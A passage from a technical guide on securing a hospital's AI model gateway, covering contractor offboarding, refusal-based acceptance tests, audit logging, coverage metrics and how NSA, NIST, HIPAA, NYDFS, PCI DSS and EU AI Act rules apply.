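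### When the contractor leaves

A contractor's account end date stops new sign-ins, but credentials issued while the account was active may keep working. If the contract ends at 17:00 on a Friday, an access token might work until 18:00 and a session until the next morning. An API key on the contractor's laptop could work for years.

On the last day the engineers should look for:

| What to find | Where to look | What to do |
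|---|---|---|
| Sessions and the tokens that renew them | Identity provider, web application, providers' consoles | End them all |
| API keys | Providers' consoles, build system | Delete them, or replace those that a running service needs |
| Service accounts and federation rules | Kubernetes, providers' consoles | Delete them, or give them a new owner |
| Certificates, registration entries and trust anchors | SPIRE, providers' certificate settings | Remove any that no current service needs |
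| Scheduled jobs and scripts | Kubernetes, build system | Delete them, or give them a new owner and a new credential |
| Shared secrets the contractor could read | Password manager, old messages | Replace them |

A trust anchor is the easiest of these to overlook and one of the most serious. A contractor with permission to manage certificates at OpenAI could have uploaded a private CA for a test and left it active. Anyone with that CA's signing key could make a certificate that OpenAI accepts in the hospital's project, although they would still need a bearer credential. OpenAI records all such changes in its audit logs, so the engineers can search for the contractor's.

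Assigning a contractor's key to a new owner changes only the name in the inventory. The contractor may still have a copy, so the new owner must also replace the key.

Deleting everything at once is also risky. If the contractor set up the leaflet translations with a personal key, deleting that key will stop the job that night. The engineers should disable the contractor's own access immediately, move each remaining service to its own identity, and then delete the old keys. This is much easier if the hospital has recorded from the start who created each credential. For a few weeks afterwards, an alert on any use of the old credentials will reveal forgotten services and attempts to get back in.

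## Testing the controls and meeting the rules

A reviewer has to send requests that the system should refuse. A proxy left in permissive mode or a key that nobody deleted doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so the hospital can't find such faults by watching legitimate callers succeed.

### An acceptance test for the hospital's endpoints

The reviewer needs an invented patient, a test clinician assigned to that patient, and a test program whose name is in the gateway's access policy. Each test starts with a valid request that succeeds. The reviewer then changes one thing and resends the request. Error 401 means a credential is missing or invalid, and 403 means the caller lacks permission.

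| Request | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the gateway from a ward workstation, with no credential | The connection fails | A summary means the gateway trusts the internal network. A 403 probably means the proxy is still in permissive mode and only the access policy stopped the call |
| Valid certificate in the canteen program's name | 403 | The gateway checks who signed a certificate but not the name in it |
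| The test program's certificate after its expiry | The connection fails | The gateway ignores expiry dates, or its clock is wrong |
| No certificate, but a header that names the batch service | The connection fails, or 403 | The gateway believes identity headers from anyone |
| Valid program certificate with an access token meant for the rota system | 401 | The gateway doesn't check a token's audience |
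| Sign-in by a test account that needs only a password | The application refuses it | The application requests MFA but doesn't check that it happened |
| The test clinician's open session, after an engineer disables the account | Refusal within the hospital's time limit | Sessions or tokens outlive the account |
| Direct call to each port on the model server | No connection | Callers can bypass the gateway, even if the reply is only an error |
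| API key for the rented model, after an administrator has turned keys off | An authentication error | The setting didn't take effect, or it covers a different resource |
| A clinician's request, changed to name the rented model | 403 | The gateway checks the caller and the path but not the model |
| A clinician's request for a patient outside their care | 403 | The policy relies on the clinician's role alone |

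Some of these tests need preparation. SPIRE replaces certificates before they expire, so the reviewer has to save a copy of the test program's certificate and key and wait for the copied certificate to expire. The reviewer can also hold one connection open past the expiry time to see whether the gateway closes it. For the API key test, an engineer has to keep a key issued before the change.

To test a removed user's access, the reviewer first uses the web application with the old session cookie, then sends the saved access token to the gateway with a valid program certificate. If the hospital's limit is five minutes, the reviewer can try both credentials every minute and record the last success.

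The reviewer should call the model server directly from two places. A call from the ward workstation tests the network rule, but if that rule works, it blocks the call before the certificate check. The reviewer should then test the certificate check by repeating the call from a machine that the network rule allows, without using the gateway's certificate.

When a reviewer tests whether a caller is blocked from a forbidden model, that model must exist and another caller must be able to use it. If the reviewer misspells the model's name, the resulting "model not found" error doesn't show whether permissions are enforced.

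### Why refusals tell more than successful calls

A gateway with no checks would answer a valid request exactly as a well-configured one does. Only a request the gateway should refuse, such as one with the canteen program's certificate, can show the difference.

A request can also fail because of a wrong address or a blocked port. If the connection fails during the handshake when the canteen certificate is used, the gateway probably rejected the certificate's issuer and never compared the name with its policy. The reviewer should count a refusal test as passed only if the valid request succeeded from the same machine and the log gives the expected reason for the refusal. The valid request also catches a gateway that refuses everyone, which would otherwise pass every refusal test while leaving clinicians unable to work.

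Most of these tests can run as a script after every change to the gateway, its policies or its certificates. The engineers who wrote the policies may overlook the same gaps when they write the script. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, recommends that outside experts audit an AI system and try to break into it before it goes into service.

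### What each log entry should contain

After an incident, the hospital needs to know who called which model, for whom, and under which rule. The gateway has these facts when it carries out a decision, so it can write them in one entry:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-23T09:14:07Z",
  "request_id": "7f3c0192",
  "program": "spiffe://hospital.example/ns/web/sa/ward-web-application",
  "certificate_serial": "4a91c7",
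  "person": "clinician-217",
  "token_id": "58d2e0",
  "model": "notes-summary",
  "model_version": "12",
  "operation": "summarise",
  "patient": "p-8c41f6",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "clinician-care-team",
  "policy_version": "31",
  "answer_tokens": 412
}
```

When the batch service makes a call on its own behalf, the log entry should contain "none" for the person, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the field for missing data. The certificate's serial number and the token's ID let engineers find every request that used a stolen credential, and neither works as a credential itself. The policy version identifies the rule that applied at the time, which somebody may have changed since.

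A refused request needs the same log entry, plus the reason for the refusal. A connection that fails during the handshake never becomes a request, so the proxy has to log it separately, with the time, the caller's address and any certificate name it could read.

The hospital should log each patient's identifier as a keyed hash, which can't be calculated without a secret key. If it logged a plain hash of a ten-digit patient number, anyone with the log could find the number by hashing all ten billion possibilities, which takes a modern graphics processor seconds. The hospital should store the key away from the logs and give it only to staff who investigate incidents. The entries still show which clinician asked about the same patient twice, so the hospital should still treat the log as confidential.

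The gateway should log only a fixed list of fields, to keep patient text and secrets out of the logs. Recording everything and deleting what looks sensitive can miss secrets in a header that a developer adds later. The list should leave out prompts, answers, cookies, access tokens and API keys. Debugging settings in the proxy or the model server can also write whole prompts to logs. An engineer can check for leaks by putting an unusual phrase in the invented patient's notes, requesting a summary, and searching every log for the phrase and the test token.

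NSA asks for more than this, including logs of inputs, outputs and the system's intermediate states. To avoid keeping a second copy of the patient notes, the hospital could record which version of each note the model received, so that an authorised investigator can retrieve the text from the records system. This doesn't preserve the model's exact answer unless the clinician saves the summary to the patient's record. If the hospital decides it needs the full text, it should keep it in a separate encrypted store with a short retention period. NSA's guidance allows such choices because it tells organisations to adapt its recommendations to their own uses and threats.

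NSA also recommends backups that nobody can change, especially for log data. An intruder with an engineer's session could otherwise delete the evidence.

### Measuring coverage

The refusal tests can't find a caller that nobody has listed. Counting can help. Suppose that in one week the hosted model answers 23,000 requests and the rented model answers 1,000. The hospital might find the following, with the last row covering three months:

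| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the rented model that used a static API key | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Requests at the hosted model with a matching gateway entry | 22,540 of 23,000 | 98% |
| People who can sign in only with phishing-resistant methods | 326 of 407 | 80% |
| Programs with their own identity and a named owner | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Leavers whose access stopped within five minutes of the account's closure | 19 of 20 | 95% |

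The second row looks good, but 460 requests to the model server either bypassed the gateway or are missing from its log, and engineers should explain all of them. The twentieth leaver may have kept access for ten minutes or for a month, so the hospital should record the longest time as well as the share.

The choice of total can also hide a problem. The 150 calls with a static key are only 0.6% of all 24,000 calls, but that total includes calls to the hosted model, which never accepted keys. The count for the rented model should come from the provider's usage records, because a script that calls the provider directly won't appear in the gateway's log.

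The first row doesn't count a stolen key that nobody has used yet, so the hospital should also count the keys that still work. On Azure, Microsoft supplies a built-in policy that reports AI resources with key access turned on when set to "audit" and blocks the setting when set to "deny". Microsoft notes that Azure OpenAI Studio, a tool for development and testing, doesn't work without key access, so a developer may have a reason to turn keys back on. Another policy checks whether diagnostic logs are on.

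These policies check settings, so sending a request with an old key is still the better test. Another Microsoft policy limits which models an organisation can deploy, but not which callers may use them, so it can't replace the test with a forbidden model.

### What official guidance asks

The NSA wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend phishing-resistant MFA for access to information and services, and authentication and authorisation on any API that the AI system exposes. They advise organisations to separate users from administrators, and to have administrators use MFA and dedicated, locked-down workstations. They also recommend attribute-based access control over role-based control where feasible, and a way to cut off a suspicious user immediately.

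The guidance is advisory and applies only to organisations that run a model themselves, so it covers the hospital's notes model but not the rented one. Later joint guidance, such as *AI Data Security* (May 2025), deals with the data used to train and run AI systems and doesn't replace the 2024 advice on access.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems through a series of overlays, which select controls and add advice. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project took this name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The work is unfinished, and the newest document on the project's page is still an outline from January.

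In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and final versions of all volumes in 2027. The January text covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. The hospital's summariser is generative AI, which a later volume covers.

Under least privilege, the outline suggests that organisations consider giving inference services "unique, non-shared identities" and restricting service accounts to specific data, models and computing resources. It assumes that the organisation already applies NIST's moderate baseline of controls, which includes MFA for user accounts. Organisations can adopt "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

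The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of controls in 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, by people outside the teams that build and run the system. It also calls for a follow-up check that each repair worked, which for the hospital means rerunning the failed test.

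The matrix builds on the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which calls for MFA for at least privileged users and access to sensitive data, and digital certificates or an equally secure alternative for programs. Neither matrix is binding by itself, but a customer can make either one binding by writing it into a supplier's contract.

### Health, finance and product rules

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule governs electronic health information. The current text, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires a hospital to limit access to authorised "persons or software programs", give each user a unique identifier, record and examine activity, and verify that a "person or entity" seeking access is who or what it claims to be. These requirements therefore apply to the batch service as well as the clinicians, but the text doesn't mention MFA.

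In January 2025 HHS, the US health department, proposed a stricter version. It would require MFA for people who access relevant systems and for any action that changes a user's privileges. A hospital would also have to verify each "technology asset" that requests access, record all activity in real time, test these controls every year and commission a yearly penetration test. The MFA requirement would have exceptions for emergencies, certain medical devices and old technology that the hospital has a written plan to replace, but in each case the hospital would normally have to use other safeguards.

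HHS estimated that the whole proposal would cost regulated organisations about $2.25 billion a year. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if breaches affected about 4.5 million fewer people a year.

The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule aren't law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* reports that the government had projected a final decision in May 2026 but now lists the proposal as a long-term action. The existing rule still applies, as HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms. A different HIPAA rule, which some people have described as a security update, became final in November 2026. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains that it changes the Privacy Rule, including how a hospital may check the identity of patients who request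 their records, but doesn't change the Security Rule.

New York's rule for financial companies goes further on MFA. The text, in Justia's *Section 500.12*, requires MFA for "any individual accessing any information systems" of a covered company. Companies with a limited exemption must use MFA in fewer cases, including remote access. Most hospitals fall outside the rule, but it might cover a health insurer in the same group.

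The earlier version of the NYDFS rules required MFA only for access from outside the network, according to Steptoe's *Final NYDFS cybersecurity rules take effect*. Since 1 November 2025, the rules have required it regardless of the user's location, according to National Law Review. A covered company therefore can't excuse staff from MFA just because they are on the internal network.

New York's Department of Financial Services published six detailed answers about its multi-factor authentication rule in December 2025 and soon revised them, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026). Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's new MFA guidance* (2026) gives 15 April as the 2026 deadline for companies' annual compliance reports. Steptoe mentions a $2 million penalty in one case of alleged violations of the wider regulation.

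The New York duty covers individuals, so it doesn't apply to a program with its own identity. The Art of Service's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.12* also mentions an exception to the narrower duty for service accounts that prohibit interactive login. A company can use an alternative to MFA if its head of information security approves it in writing and reviews it annually.

PCI DSS 4.0.1, the security standard for card payments, binds companies mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks. It would affect the hospital's endpoint only if the endpoint handled card data or connected to systems that do. The standard requires MFA for access to those systems but exempts application accounts that perform automated functions. It separately prohibits writing those accounts' passwords into scripts.

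Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and the article mentions neither MFA nor certificates. The system's provider is responsible for compliance. A tool that summarises notes isn't automatically high-risk, but could be if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

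### Where a compliant system could still fail

| Source | Binding? | Names MFA for people? | Covers programs? | Test that a compliant system could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | No | Yes, phishing-resistant | Yes, through API authentication | Removed user's open session |
| NIST outline | No | Assumed from the baseline | Yes, with unique identities suggested | Expired certificate |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Only by contract | Yes, in the older matrix | Yes, with certificates or an equivalent | Any of them, between yearly assessments |
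| HIPAA rule in force | Yes | No | Yes | Sign-in with a password alone |
| HIPAA proposal | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Token meant for another service |
| New York 500.12 | Yes | Yes | No | Certificate with the wrong name |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | By contract | Yes, for card-data systems | Partly | Forbidden model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the dates above | No | Not by name | Depends on the measures the provider chose |

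If the hospital group's insurer gives every employee a passkey and requires it everywhere, it meets New York's MFA requirement, but its model gateway could still accept a certificate with the wrong name. The regulation's MFA section doesn't address that fault, although other sections might.

A hospital could satisfy HIPAA's current wording on identification and authentication by giving 400 clinicians unique usernames and passwords, but a relay phishing site would defeat all of those sign-ins. HIPAA also requires each hospital to analyse its risks, so a regulator could still decide that passwords alone were inadequate.

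A dated record of the refusal tests, with the matching log entries, is useful evidence under any of these rules. The insurer could use it to support its yearly report in New York, and the hospital would already have much of what HHS proposes to require.
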